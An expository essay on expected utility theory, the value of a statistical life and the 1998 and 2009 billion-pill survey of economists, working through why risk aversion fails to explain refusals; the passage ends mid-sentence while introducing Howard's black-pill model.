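# The billion-pill experiment, risk aversion, and how AI developers should weigh small chances of catastrophe

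## What does expected utility theory say about a small chance of death?

In February 1998, the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics were asked by e-mail whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills for one million French francs (about $170,000 at the time), paid if they survived. One pill would be lethal and the rest harmless. Just over half of the 64 who answered refused, as Chanel and Chichilnisky report in *Valuing life* (2011).

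Those refusals are a puzzle for expected utility theory, the standard economic account of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. On ordinary assumptions about how much people value their lives, taking the pill is by far the better choice under the theory. Governments use the same theory to decide how much a safer road is worth. Companies that build advanced AI systems face the related question of how much a tiny chance of a terrible outcome should count against a large and likely benefit. To work out whether the refusers or the theory is wrong, we need some details of the theory.

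### Gambles and utilities

A gamble (decision theorists also say "lottery") is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The pill is a gamble with two outcomes: you live and are a million francs richer, with probability 0.999999999, or you die, with probability 0.000000001. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. To get the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

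EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The theory's advice is to choose the option for which this sum is largest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to explain where utility numbers come from. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is then the probability at which you would be indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a ticket that sends you to Cardiff with that probability and to Amsterdam otherwise. If that probability is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4 and all your choices would stay the same. Utility in this sense represents which gambles a person prefers, rather than an amount of pleasure.

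In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options, and transitivity means that the comparisons never run in a circle. Independence means that if two gambles share a component, that component doesn't affect which is better. Continuity, the axiom at issue in the pill question, guarantees that the ticket procedure always works. The procedure assigns death a utility in the same way as Bangkok, by finding what chance of it a person would accept in exchange for something else. If the person would accept no chance of death, however small, the procedure can't assign it a utility.

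### Risk aversion

Most people would not swap a sure $50 for a coin flip between $100 and nothing, although the average payoff is the same. Expected utility theory explains this by the shape of the utility function for money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to solve the St Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a game whose prize starts at one unit and doubles with every toss of a coin until the first heads. The average payoff is infinite, yet nobody will pay much to play. Bernoulli suggested that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra coin is worth less than the one before. Someone with that utility function and a wealth of 10 units would pay at most 2.88 units to play (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013, *Risk and choice*). A function that flattens out like this is concave, and in expected utility theory a person is risk-averse exactly when their utility function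 is concave.

How risk-averse someone is depends on how sharply the curve bends. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, gives the short derivation. Take a person with wealth w who faces a small gamble ε that pays zero on average, and let a be the sure loss that would be exactly as bad:

E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a)

Approximate the left side by u(w) + ½·u″(w)·Var(ε) and the right side by u(w) − a·u′(w), where u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of u. Solving for a gives

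a ≈ ½ · [−u″(w)/u′(w)] · Var(ε)

The term in square brackets is the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Multiplying it by w gives relative risk aversion, which applies to bets on a share of one's wealth.

A utility function with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has the form u(x) = −exp(−γx), where γ is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. One with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) has the form u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or log x when ρ equals 1.

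A coin flip shows how logarithmic and CARA utility differ. Somebody with $100,000 faces a fair flip to win or lose $10,000. Under logarithmic utility, the flip is as good as having $99,499 for certain, so the person would pay about $501 to avoid it. Under CARA with γ = 0.00001, they would pay about $499. If they were ten times richer, they would still pay $499 under CARA but only about $50 under logarithmic utility. The logarithmic result looks more like how rich people behave.

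Toda puts most people's relative risk aversion between 2 and 5, and cites 10 as a suggested upper bound. At 2, a person would accept a 50 per cent chance of losing a tenth of their lifetime income only if they would otherwise gain at least 12.5 per cent. At 5, the gain would have to be about 20 per cent.

### The price of a small chance of death

Bringing death in requires one more utility. Write u_L(w) for the utility of being alive with wealth w, and u_D for the utility of being dead. Suppose someone takes on an extra chance q of dying in return for a payment m, collected only by survivors. The smallest acceptable payment, the person's willingness to accept, makes the deal exactly as good as no deal:

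(1 − q)·u_L(w + m) + q·u_D = u_L(w)

When q and m are small, u_L(w + m) is close to u_L(w) + m·u_L′(w). Put that in, drop the term that contains q times m (a small number times a small number), and rearrange:

m/q ≈ [u_L(w) − u_D] / u_L′(w)

This ratio is the value of a statistical life. The numerator is the utility the person would lose by dying, and dividing by the marginal utility of money converts that loss into dollars. Richer people get less utility from an extra dollar, so the equation implies that they will charge more to take a given risk.

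Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, consider the reverse of this problem, in which a person pays to reduce a risk. In their model, money still has some value after death because it goes to heirs. Their worked example sets utility at 10 + 5·log w in life and log w in death, with wealth w of 50. For someone who is otherwise safe, this gives a value of a statistical life of about 256, or five times the person's wealth. The value can exceed wealth because it is a rate for small risks, and nobody pays the whole sum. The rate changes when the risks are large. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure, since the money is of little use to someone who will probably be "dead anyway".

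In practice, analysts estimate the rate from what people pay or say they would pay. *How to Value a Life*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that the average US resident will pay about $1,200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. If 10,000 people each pay that amount, they spend $12 million in total and prevent one death on average. Despite its name, the figure doesn't measure the moral worth of anyone's life.

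Official numbers are in the same range. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) comes with a table of current values, which since March 2026 has listed $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased because prices and incomes have risen.

For the pill, take a lower and rounder number, $5 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of death is then worth

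$5,000,000 × 0.000000001 = $0.005

or half a cent. At the Department's $14.2 million it is worth about a cent and a half. The e-mail offered roughly 34 million times the half-cent. The approximation above would be a poor guide to the utility of a million francs, which is not a small change in most people's wealth, but it does not have to be. It only has to find the smallest acceptable payment, and anyone who would swallow the pill for half a cent would surely do it for a million francs.

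### Continuity and monotone continuity

All of this assumes that death has a finite utility, and continuity is the axiom that secures it. In words: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In symbols, with ≻ for "is preferred to" and ∼ for "is exactly as good as", Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, states it in this way:

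If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p, with 0 < p < 1, such that B ∼ [A with probability p, C with probability 1 − p].

Let A be living with some extra money, B living without it, and C dying. Expected utility theory then gives the exact chance of death at which the person is indifferent:

q* = [u(A) − u(B)] / [u(A) − u(C)]

A smaller prize reduces the numerator and therefore q*, but q* stays above zero as long as the prize is worth anything and u(C) is finite. If the value of a statistical life is $5 million, q* for a one-cent prize is about two in a billion.

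Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person has to accept this. Many people find it hard to accept, yet they will cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which also carries a small chance of death.

Arrow used a related axiom, monotone continuity, which he credited to the mathematician Villegas. It applies in a more general setting with no given probabilities, only states of the world, events (sets of states), and actions whose consequences depend on the state. Arrow therefore defined "a small enough chance" using a vanishing sequence of events E₁, E₂, E₃, …, in which each event is contained in the one before and no state belongs to all of them. Events far along such a sequence count as small. For example, Eᵢ could be the event that a random number strictly between 0 and 1 is less than 1/i. No number belongs to every Eᵢ, because 1/i eventually falls below it.

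The axiom, in the form that Chichilnisky reproduces in *The topology of fear* (2009), runs as follows:

Suppose a ≻ b. Take any consequence c and any vanishing sequence {Eᵢ}. Let aᵢ be the action that yields c on Eᵢ and the same consequences as a elsewhere, and define bᵢ from b in the same way. Then for all sufficiently large i, aᵢ ≻ b and a ≻ bᵢ.

Under monotone continuity, changing what happens in a sufficiently unlikely event does not reverse a strict preference, however bad the change. Continuity implies that there is an exact probability at which a person is indifferent between a gamble and a sure thing, which monotone continuity does not. The difference matters little for the pill, since either axiom rules out a person who prefers more money to less but would refuse the pill however small the chance of death.

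### Arrow's cent

In *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (1966), Arrow illustrates what monotone continuity implies with three actions. The first brings you a cent, the second brings you nothing, and the third brings you a cent together with a small chance of death. Since you prefer a cent to nothing, monotone continuity implies that you must also prefer the third action to the second once the chance of death is small enough. Arrow granted that being willing to risk your life for a cent may seem "outrageous at first blush".

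Chanel and Chichilnisky calculate the acceptable risk in a variant where the choice is between two cents for certain and five cents with a chance of death. If a statistical life is valued at $5.5 million, the three extra cents justify a chance of death of about 5.5 in a billion.

In reply, Arrow replaced the cent with a billion dollars. Most people can then imagine a chance of death small enough to accept, and the axiom has the same form in both cases. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks death is infinitely bad, so that no prize could make up for any chance of it. It is weaker against someone who would run a tiny risk for a billion dollars but none for a cent. Chichilnisky thinks this combination is reasonable, because whether a small chance of death is acceptable depends on what else is at stake.

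Under expected utility theory, being willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for a billion dollars implies being willing to accept some nonzero chance of death for a cent. If you would accept the first gamble, the utility you would lose by dying is at most about a million times what you would gain from the billion dollars. That loss is finite, so multiplying it by a small enough probability makes it smaller than the benefit of a cent.

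The pill question lies between Arrow's two cases. A million francs is not a trivial sum, and if a statistical life is valued at $5 million, the pill's risk is half the risk that would be worth taking for one cent under expected utility theory.

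## What did the billion-pill experiment ask, and what did people answer?

Olivier Chanel e-mailed the question to his colleagues at GREQAM, an economics research centre in Aix-Marseille. He presented the pill as an imaginary game with a tax-free prize, and they could answer yes or no.

A chance of one in a billion is hard to picture. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, describe the micromort, a unit for small risks of death that Ronald Howard suggested in the 1970s and that equals a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A general anaesthetic carries about ten micromorts, not counting the operation itself, and the pill carries a thousandth of one, so the anaesthetic is about as dangerous as 10,000 of the pills. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, told their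 survey participants that a UK adult aged 20 to 49 has a 1 in 100 chance of dying over ten years. If we spread that chance evenly, such a person runs a one-in-a-billion risk of death about every half minute.

### The answers

In 1998, 33 of the 64 people who replied refused the pill and 31 accepted it. Chanel and Chichilnisky found no significant differences between refusers and accepters in gender, age, job, income or parenthood. For example, 13 of the 33 refusers had children, as did 12 of the 31 accepters.

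Chanel sent the question out again in January 2009, apparently with a prize of €182,000 to allow for inflation. Of the original 64 people, two had died, he could not trace three, and two did not reply. The other 57 answered again, and 63 new people answered for the first time. Of these 120 people, 77 refused, or 64 per cent, up from 52 per cent in the first survey.

Of the 57 people who answered twice, 42 gave the same answer as they had 11 years before. If they had all tossed a coin both times, only about 28 would have matched, so the answers were not just whims. Of the other 15, 12 moved from yes to no and three moved from no to yes. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. The drift towards refusal is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it comes from only 15 people.

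### €152 trillion for a life

The refusals imply an enormous value of a statistical life. A refuser's smallest acceptable payment must be more than the prize. A million francs converts to €152,450, so a refuser's value of a statistical life must be more than

€152,450 / 0.000000001 = €152,450,000,000,000

or about €152 trillion. Chanel and Chichilnisky point out that this is seven times what the whole world produced in 1998. The studies they cite usually put the value between $1.7 million and $7 million.

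Chanel and Chichilnisky present the €152 trillion as a sign that the theory has gone wrong, and it shouldn't be read as a measurement. The division also assumes that the last franc of the prize is worth as much as the first, which is doubtful for a sum that could buy a house. In *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2015) drop that assumption and look for utility functions under which someone with an ordinary value of life would refuse the pill.

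Chanel and Chichilnisky sometimes give the prize as $220,000, and Blasco and Chichilnisky repeat that figure. But at the 1998 exchange rate that Chanel and Chichilnisky report, 5.9 francs to the dollar, the prize of a million francs was worth about $170,000. Converting the same sum in euros, €152,450, to $220,000 requires a rate of about $1.44 to the euro, which did not yet exist in February 1998. The error doesn't affect the argument, because $170 trillion and $220 trillion are both absurd prices for a life.

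### Why people changed their minds

Five of the 15 people who changed their answer explained why. One switched to yes after noticing that they took "much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward". A parent who now had two children did not want to add even a tiny risk of causing the children pain. Another had since married and had twins, and wanted nothing more. A fourth now thought differently about what their death would mean for their relatives.

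The fifth found a one-in-a-billion risk more attractive for a million francs than for €182,000, while acknowledging that the two sums would buy about the same. This is surprising from a member of a quantitative economics centre, because someone whose answer depends on the number of digits in the prize isn't comparing utilities as the theory requires.

The percentages that Chanel and Chichilnisky report allow us to work out how many people in each group changed their answer:

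| Group | Answered twice | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 10 |
| Men | 37 | 5 |
| Had a child between the surveys | 31 | 11 |
| Did not | 26 | 4 |
| Over 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Under 50 | 52 | 13 |

The clearest difference is between women and men, and nobody has explained it. Chanel and Chichilnisky also fitted a statistical model in which being a woman raises the chance of a change by 40 percentage points and being over 50 raises it by 58, though the age effect is based on five people. The model classifies 48 of the 57 people correctly, compared with 42 if you predict "no change" for everyone.

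Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that family circumstances may be the main influence on people's answers. They write that nine of the 15 people who changed their answers had had children since 1998, but their table implies 11, which fits the significance level they report (p = 0.081). Even with 11, the evidence is thin. Of the 42 people who did not change, 20 had also had children, and in the full 2009 sample, 67 per cent of parents refused compared with 59 per cent of people without children, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

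Expected utility theory can allow for parents having more to lose by dying, but even having twins is also too small a change to explain the switch from accepting the pill to refusing it. If someone accepted in 1998 with a value of a statistical life of $5 million, then on the simple calculation above, that value would have to increase more than thirty-million-fold before they refused in 2009. More likely the children changed how people thought about the question, for instance by making any avoidable risk seem irresponsible.

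The 2009 questionnaire also included a 0-to-5 scale for rating how much changes in nine factors had influenced each person's answer. Opinion about "this type of issue" had the highest average, 2.15, but this is not very informative because it nearly restates the answer. Perception of the probability was next at 2.01, followed by family at 1.83. Health was lowest at 0.82. Seventeen people gave every factor a zero.

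People who gave high marks to family or to their perception of the probability were more likely to have changed their answer. The mark for probability is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether one in a billion had come to seem larger or smaller.

Chanel and Chichilnisky conjecture that a tiny chance had come to seem larger because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before that day, two airliners crashing into the World Trade Center within an hour would have seemed extremely unlikely, and then it happened, with saturation coverage. On their account, this could explain why newcomers in 2009 answered much as the returning members did. But anything else that affected both groups could also explain it. The questionnaire, as they describe it, had no item about the attacks, and the answers don't show which explanation is right.

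### Does it matter that nobody was paid?

Many economists distrust answers to hypothetical questions, because people with nothing at stake may not think hard or may say what makes them look good. Chanel and Chichilnisky couldn't pay people for real, and they argue that they didn't need to. They cite a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth of 74 experiments with varying incentives, most of which found that payment had no effect on average performance. Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that money matters mainly when a task takes serious mental effort or gives people a reason to lie. They add that the pill question took five minutes and that the volunteers knew the experimenter, would receive a summary of the results and probably found the topic entertaining.

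This is a reasonable defence against the charge of carelessness, and the stability of the answers over 11 years supports it. It is less convincing as evidence that people would do what they said, because performing better at a task doesn't mean you can accurately predict what you would do if offered a million francs. Some people who refused might have taken the pill, and some who said yes might have backed out. Chanel and Chichilnisky acknowledge this weakness in studies of stated preferences. They also acknowledge that people respond poorly to differences between small probabilities, so studies of smaller risks tend to produce higher values of life.

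The 1998 sample was only 64 people, all colleagues at one institution. If they had been a random sample of some larger population, the share of refusers in that population could plausibly lie anywhere between 39 and 64 per cent. They weren't, so even that range is a poor guide to the public. But their expertise makes the result more interesting. Of the 64, 84 per cent had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics, and it is hard to believe that half of them didn't understand how large a billion is. Even if only a fifth had refused, expected utility theory would still have to account for that fifth, so the puzzle doesn't depend on the exact share.

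### One payment and one probability

The most serious limit of the surveys is that Chanel asked about one payment and one probability. A refusal shows only that the person would not accept a one-in-a-billion risk for that prize. It doesn't show whether twice as much money, a billion dollars, or no amount would have changed their answer, or what they would have said if there had been a trillion pills.

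Blasco and Chichilnisky nevertheless write that some subjects "would not take a pill no matter what", whatever the probability of picking the deadly one. The surveys Chanel and Chichilnisky describe can't support this claim, because everyone in them faced only a one-in-a-billion probability. The claim matters because continuity rules out only a refusal at every probability. Someone who refuses at one in a billion but accepts at one in a trillion can still fit expected utility theory if their value of a statistical life is high enough.

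The little evidence about the refusers' limits, however, suggests that at least some of them don't regard death as infinitely bad. According to Chanel and Chichilnisky, three people said that the amount was "not big enough", another found it too small to change their life dramatically, and another would have said yes if almost destitute. These people have a price, which is very high for a one-in-a-billion risk but not infinite.

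### Are flat refusals peculiar to death?

People also refuse to take on much more ordinary risks for money. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, interviewed over 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, about an insecticide or a toilet bowl cleaner. Each bottle carried a 15-in-10,000 chance of each of two injuries, such as eye burns or poisoning by gas. The interviewers asked what discount the shoppers would want if each risk rose to 16 in 10,000. Depending on the pair of injuries, between 61.5 and 77.2 per cent said the product would be too risky to buy at any discount, although interviewers also asked how much they would have to be paid to use it.

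The same shoppers would pay only modest amounts to make the product safer. Those without young children would pay an average of $1.04 more for a $10 insecticide if both risks were cut by five in 10,000. Shoppers who did name a price for accepting extra risk asked for between 6 and 42 times as much per unit of risk as shoppers would pay for a reduction. So people may have refused the pill partly because they dislike selling their safety in general, which has little to do with death or with odds of one in a billion. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* reports that people usually ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even when it is as harmless as a coffee mug.

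People sometimes accept a risk of death for less than the standard value of a statistical life implies. *How Undervalued is the Covid-19 Vaccine?* (Carlin, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) found that the median person would delay a second vaccine dose for about $200, only 32 per cent of the implied amount. Perhaps people ask for less here than in the pill experiment because waiting for a vaccine feels like leaving things as they are, rather than choosing to risk death.

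About half of Chanel's colleagues turned down a million francs, which counts against a conjecture by Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports his view that the compensation people demand falls faster than the probability of death, until they might ask for nothing to accept truly minuscule risks.

### What a better experiment would vary

Nobody appears to have repeated the pill survey elsewhere. Chanel and Chichilnisky published it in *Ecological Economics* in 2013, and none of the eight works that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing it mentions a replication in its title. *The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2009) describes the pair's other experiment, which replaces death with 40 years of detention.

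A better survey would offer each person a range of payments. In one question from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, people choose the lowest payment they would accept to test a vaccine that carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal disease. The ten options run from $10 to "$5,000,000 or more". Someone with a value of a statistical life of $5 million should want about $5,000. Similar options for the pill would have separated people who wanted a little more than a million francs from people who wanted far more.

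It would also vary the probability, as Cooper and colleagues did with 300 people in the UK in April 2025. They began with an even chance of the worse outcome and lowered it each time someone refused, down to one in a million. They used pictograms and everyday comparisons to make the numbers vivid. In one gamble, the participant could stay in a life of illness and loneliness or take a treatment that would either improve it somewhat or kill them. The median participant refused at an even chance of death and accepted at one in five. By contrast, half of Chanel's colleagues refused the pill at one in a billion, which suggests that the risk people will accept depends heavily on what they have to gain.

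Cooper and colleagues also asked participants to choose policies for a whole population. Some participants refused gambles involving death even at a chance of one in a million, the lowest offered. Cooper and colleagues described these people as having "infinite risk aversion", treating refusal at one in a million as refusal at any chance. Testing chances as low as one in a trillion would give stronger evidence, though no finite list of probabilities can prove that a person would refuse at any chance.

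Two control questions would be easy to add. One would replace death with a loss of €152,450. Chanel and Chichilnisky would bet that most of their subjects would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss, but they did not ask. The other would offer the same prize for swallowing a pill from a pile with no poison in it, since some people may dislike swallowing strange pills for money.

It would also help to ask people how dangerous they thought the pill really was. Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, cite earlier research in which people associated higher rewards with higher risks. If a stranger offered you a million francs to swallow a supposedly harmless pill, you would probably suspect that something was wrong with it. People who brought that suspicion to Chanel's imaginary game and refused were judging a much more dangerous pill than the one described.

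## Can risk aversion explain why people refuse the pill?

If refusing the pill is just a strong case of ordinary risk aversion, it is consistent with expected utility theory, because a concave utility function already allows for it. Blasco and Chichilnisky test this explanation, and at first the numbers seem to support it, since with enough risk aversion, someone who values their life at a few million dollars would refuse the pill.

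### Treating death as a loss of money

Blasco and Chichilnisky treat a person's life as if it were part of their wealth. Before the offer, the person has l dollars, where l is the unknown value of their life. A harmless pill raises this to l + r, where r is the prize, which they put at $220,000. The lethal pill takes away l and leaves r. If p is the one-in-a-billion chance of death, a person who is exactly indifferent satisfies

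p·u(r) + (1 − p)·u(l + r) = u(l)

The same function u applies to the living and the dead, so dying is equivalent to losing l dollars.

If u is a straight line, the equation reduces to l = r/p, or $220 trillion. With the CARA function u(x) = −exp(−γx), it becomes

p·exp(−γr) + (1 − p)·exp(−γ(l + r)) = exp(−γl)

Multiply both sides by exp(γ(l + r)):

p·exp(γl) + (1 − p) = exp(γr)

Then solve for l:

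l = (1/γ)·ln[(exp(γr) − 1 + p)/p]

If γ = 0.00001, then γr is 2.2 and exp(2.2) is about 9.025, so the term in square brackets is about 8.025 billion. Its natural logarithm is 22.81. Dividing by γ gives l ≈ $2.28 million, so a small amount of curvature reduces the value of life from $220 trillion to an ordinary-looking figure.

CARA utility has a ceiling of 0, however much money someone has. Someone with $2.28 million is already at about −0.0000000001, so the prize can add at most one ten-billionth. Dying reduces utility by about 0.11, around a billion times as much, so a one-in-a-billion chance of death cancels the gain.

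Blasco and Chichilnisky also try the power function u(x) = −x^(−k), which is a CRRA function with relative risk aversion of k + 1. They look for parameters that put l between $1.7 million and $7 million, the range they take from the literature. Solving their equation again gives the following:

| Utility function | l as reported | l recalculated | Relative risk aversion at wealth l |
|---|---|---|---|
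| CARA, γ = 10^(−5.53) | $7.0 million | $7.0 million | 21 |
| CARA, γ = 10^(−4.86) | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | 24 |
| Power, k = 5.3 | $7.0 million | $7.6 million | 6.3 |
| Power, k = 10 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | 11 |

The third row contains a small error, since it takes a k of about 5.45 to get $7.0 million. The last column shows a bigger problem, which is that all four fits require more risk aversion than the 2 to 5 that Toda considers typical.

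The paper is inconsistent about what these fits show. Blasco and Chichilnisky write in the abstract that the "risk aversion phenomenon cannot explain the experimental results found", but in the conclusion that for some subjects "risk aversion could be a solution". The statements differ because Blasco and Chichilnisky believe some people would refuse the pill at any odds. The surveys can't show that such people exist. For the answers Chanel collected, their equation supports the statement in the conclusion rather than the one in the abstract.

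### Small bets are a weak test

Blasco and Chichilnisky test whether these functions are realistic by applying them to a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Someone with the CARA function (γ = 0.00001) would value the toss at $149.98, close to its average payoff of $150. Someone with the power function (k = 7) would value it at $110.30. Most people would rather have the toss than $110.30, so Blasco and Chichilnisky reject the power function and keep CARA.

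The $110.30 figure is a mistake because it comes from treating $100 and $200 as the person's entire wealth, although in the pill calculation the same person has a life worth millions. If the person starts with $3 million, the value of life that Blasco and Chichilnisky use later in the paper, the power function values the toss at about $149.997. It then passes the test by a wider margin than CARA, whose result does not depend on wealth.

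Both functions imply implausible choices about larger bets. Under CARA with γ = 0.00001, a person facing an even chance of a loss or a gain would need a possible gain of $100.10 to risk losing $100, about $11,100 to risk $10,000, and about $104,600 to risk $50,000. Once the possible loss reaches $69,315, no gain is large enough, so they would turn down an even chance of losing $70,000 or winning a trillion dollars. Refusing might be sensible for someone with $70,000 in savings, but under CARA a billionaire with the same γ would also refuse. The power function with k = 7 has the same problem at higher stakes. Someone with $3 million would refuse an even chance of losing $283,000, whatever they could win.

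In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin explained why small bets reveal little. He proved that under expected utility theory, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones.

Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. The $100 they might lose must have more utility for them than the $110 they might gain. Since the utility curve flattens as wealth rises, a dollar at the top of the $210 range between the two outcomes is worth at most 100/110 as much as a dollar at the bottom. The value of a dollar falls by at least the same factor with each further $210 of wealth. After 100 such steps, or $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than one thirteen-thousandth of what it was worth at the start, so hardly any prize can make up for a moderate loss.

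*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that refusing the $100 bet over a narrow range of wealth is enough to imply extreme aversion to larger risks. This answers one defence of expected utility theory, which is that nobody would refuse the bet at every level of wealth because people become less averse to a fixed bet as they get richer. Someone who refuses the bet throughout a range of $30,000 must also, at the top of that range, refuse a gamble with 1,699 chances in 1,700 of winning $1 million and one chance of losing $30,000. This gamble looks a lot like the pill, with a loss of money in place of death.

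A person with the CARA function above would accept the $100 bet, so Rabin's theorem doesn't count directly against that function. But the theorem implies that, under expected utility theory, anyone with a reasonable attitude to large bets must be almost indifferent to risk in small ones. The fact that the function predicts accepting the $100 bet is therefore very little evidence about whether it explains choices about death.

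Abandoning expected utility theory does not necessarily avoid the argument, because Safra and Segal extend it to several rival theories in which people also judge a gamble by the total wealth it would leave them with. Yaari's theory is one exception. In it, utility rises at a constant rate with wealth, and caution comes from the way people weight probabilities.

### Two values of life

The fits have a more serious problem. The range of $1.7 million to $7 million comes from studies of the value of a statistical life, which is a price per unit of risk. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's equation, l is the sum of money whose loss would be as bad as dying. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, call this the monetary value of life and distinguish it from the value of a statistical life. In this model the two are equal if utility is linear, but they can differ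 greatly if it is concave.

The formula from the first section gives the value of a statistical life for the CARA person with l = $2.28 million, if we count death as having no wealth:

[u(l) − u(0)]/u′(l) = [exp(γl) − 1]/γ ≈ $800 trillion

So this person doesn't have an ordinary value of a statistical life. We didn't need the formula to see this, because the prize divided by the risk is $220 trillion whatever utility function we choose.

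The same person's other prices are very strange:

- For a one-in-a-billion chance of death, they want $220,000.
- For a one-in-a-million chance, they want about $900,000.
- For certain death, they want $2.28 million.

This person would accept certain death for only about ten times the payment they would need to swallow the pill, because they keep the payment after dying, and being dead with $2.28 million counts as exactly as good as being alive without it. An extra dollar is also worth about eight billion times as much to them dead as alive. The usual assumption, as Eeckhoudt and Hammitt set it out, is the opposite: money is worth more to people who survive.

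Chanel's question offered the prize only to survivors. If we correct the equation so that someone who dies is left with nothing, l falls slightly to $2.06 million, but the value of a statistical life is still about $89 trillion.

### Giving death its own utility

The model in the first section avoids these oddities by giving death a utility of its own, u_D, with no assumption that it resembles poverty. In that model, a person with wealth w turns down a prize m that carries a chance q of death if the gamble would lower their expected utility. Without assuming that m is small, and dropping a factor of 1 − q that is almost exactly 1, we can turn this condition into a lower limit on the value of a statistical life V:

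V > [u(w + m) − u(w)] / [q·u′(w)]

The numerator is the utility of the whole prize, and dividing by u′(w) converts it into dollars at the person's current rate, so this works for both large and small prizes.

Take someone with $100,000. Under logarithmic utility, winning $220,000 multiplies their wealth by 3.2, and the logarithm of 3.2 is 1.163. The prize is therefore worth as much to them as $116,300 would be if every dollar counted as much as the first. Dividing by one billionth gives $116 trillion. Here are the results for several functions:

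| Utility of money | Refusing the pill implies V above |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $220 trillion |
| Logarithmic | $116 trillion |
| CARA, γ = 0.00001 | $89 trillion |
| CRRA, ρ = 2 | $69 trillion |
| CRRA, ρ = 10 | $11 trillion |

Risk aversion lowers the value of a statistical life needed to explain refusing the pill, because it makes the later dollars of the prize worth less. But even with a relative risk aversion of 10, at the top of the plausible range, that value is still hundreds of thousands of times the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. Someone with only $1,000 and the same relative risk aversion would still need a value above $111 billion to refuse.

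If the refusers really do value their lives this highly, expected utility theory could account for their refusals, but they should also be willing to pay a lot to avoid other tiny risks. At a relative risk aversion of 10, a refuser with $100,000 should be willing to pay at least $7,400 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of death. A UK adult aged 20 to 49 runs about that much risk every half minute (see the last section). Anyone with these preferences would spend their savings on tiny improvements in safety, and nothing in Chanel's surveys suggests that his colleagues did.

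Trying more utility functions would not help, because any concave function that explains refusing the pill also implies refusing an extremely favorable bet. Suppose someone has a value of a statistical life of $5 million, so that the pill's risk is equivalent to losing half a cent. They will refuse only if $220,000 adds no more utility than half a cent would at their current marginal utility. If they are risk-averse, losing one cent lowers their utility by at least a full cent's worth at that rate. Losing a cent would therefore hurt them more than winning $220,000 would help them, and they would have to turn down a coin flip that cost a cent on heads and paid $220,000 on tails.

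People who are more risk-averse in the technical sense don't automatically demand more money to risk their lives. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt distinguish this sense from a dislike of the risk of death, which makes people charge more for that risk by definition. Technical risk aversion is a dislike of gambles whose outcomes are more spread out around the same average. A risk of death has two fixed outcomes, living and dying, and nobody can make them more or less spread out. So the formula for the value of a statistical life contains the slope of the utility function at current wealth but not its curvature.

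Curvature can still matter indirectly, depending on what we hold fixed when we change it. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt show that more risk aversion raises the value of a statistical life if we fix the monetary value of life and assume that people don't care what they leave behind. If we instead fix the slope of utility at current wealth and the utility gap between life and death, more risk aversion has no effect.

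Blasco and Chichilnisky in effect chose the first option. They held the monetary value of life at a few million dollars, so curvature raised the value of a statistical life into the trillions. That is a poor choice of what to hold fixed, because economists can estimate the price of small risks from wages and surveys, but it is much harder to observe what financial loss a person would consider as bad as death.

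### Howard's black pill

In 1980 Ronald Howard, who proposed the micromort, analysed almost the same thought experiment. His paper appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard's black pill kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, and whoever takes it receives x dollars. He also used an exponential utility function, but he applied it to a person's whole future instead of to a sum of money that stands for life.

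In his model, a future has two ingredients: a constant amount c to spend each year beyond bare survival, and a remaining lifetime of ℓ years. If ℓ̄ is the person's life expectancy, Howard measures the worth of a future by

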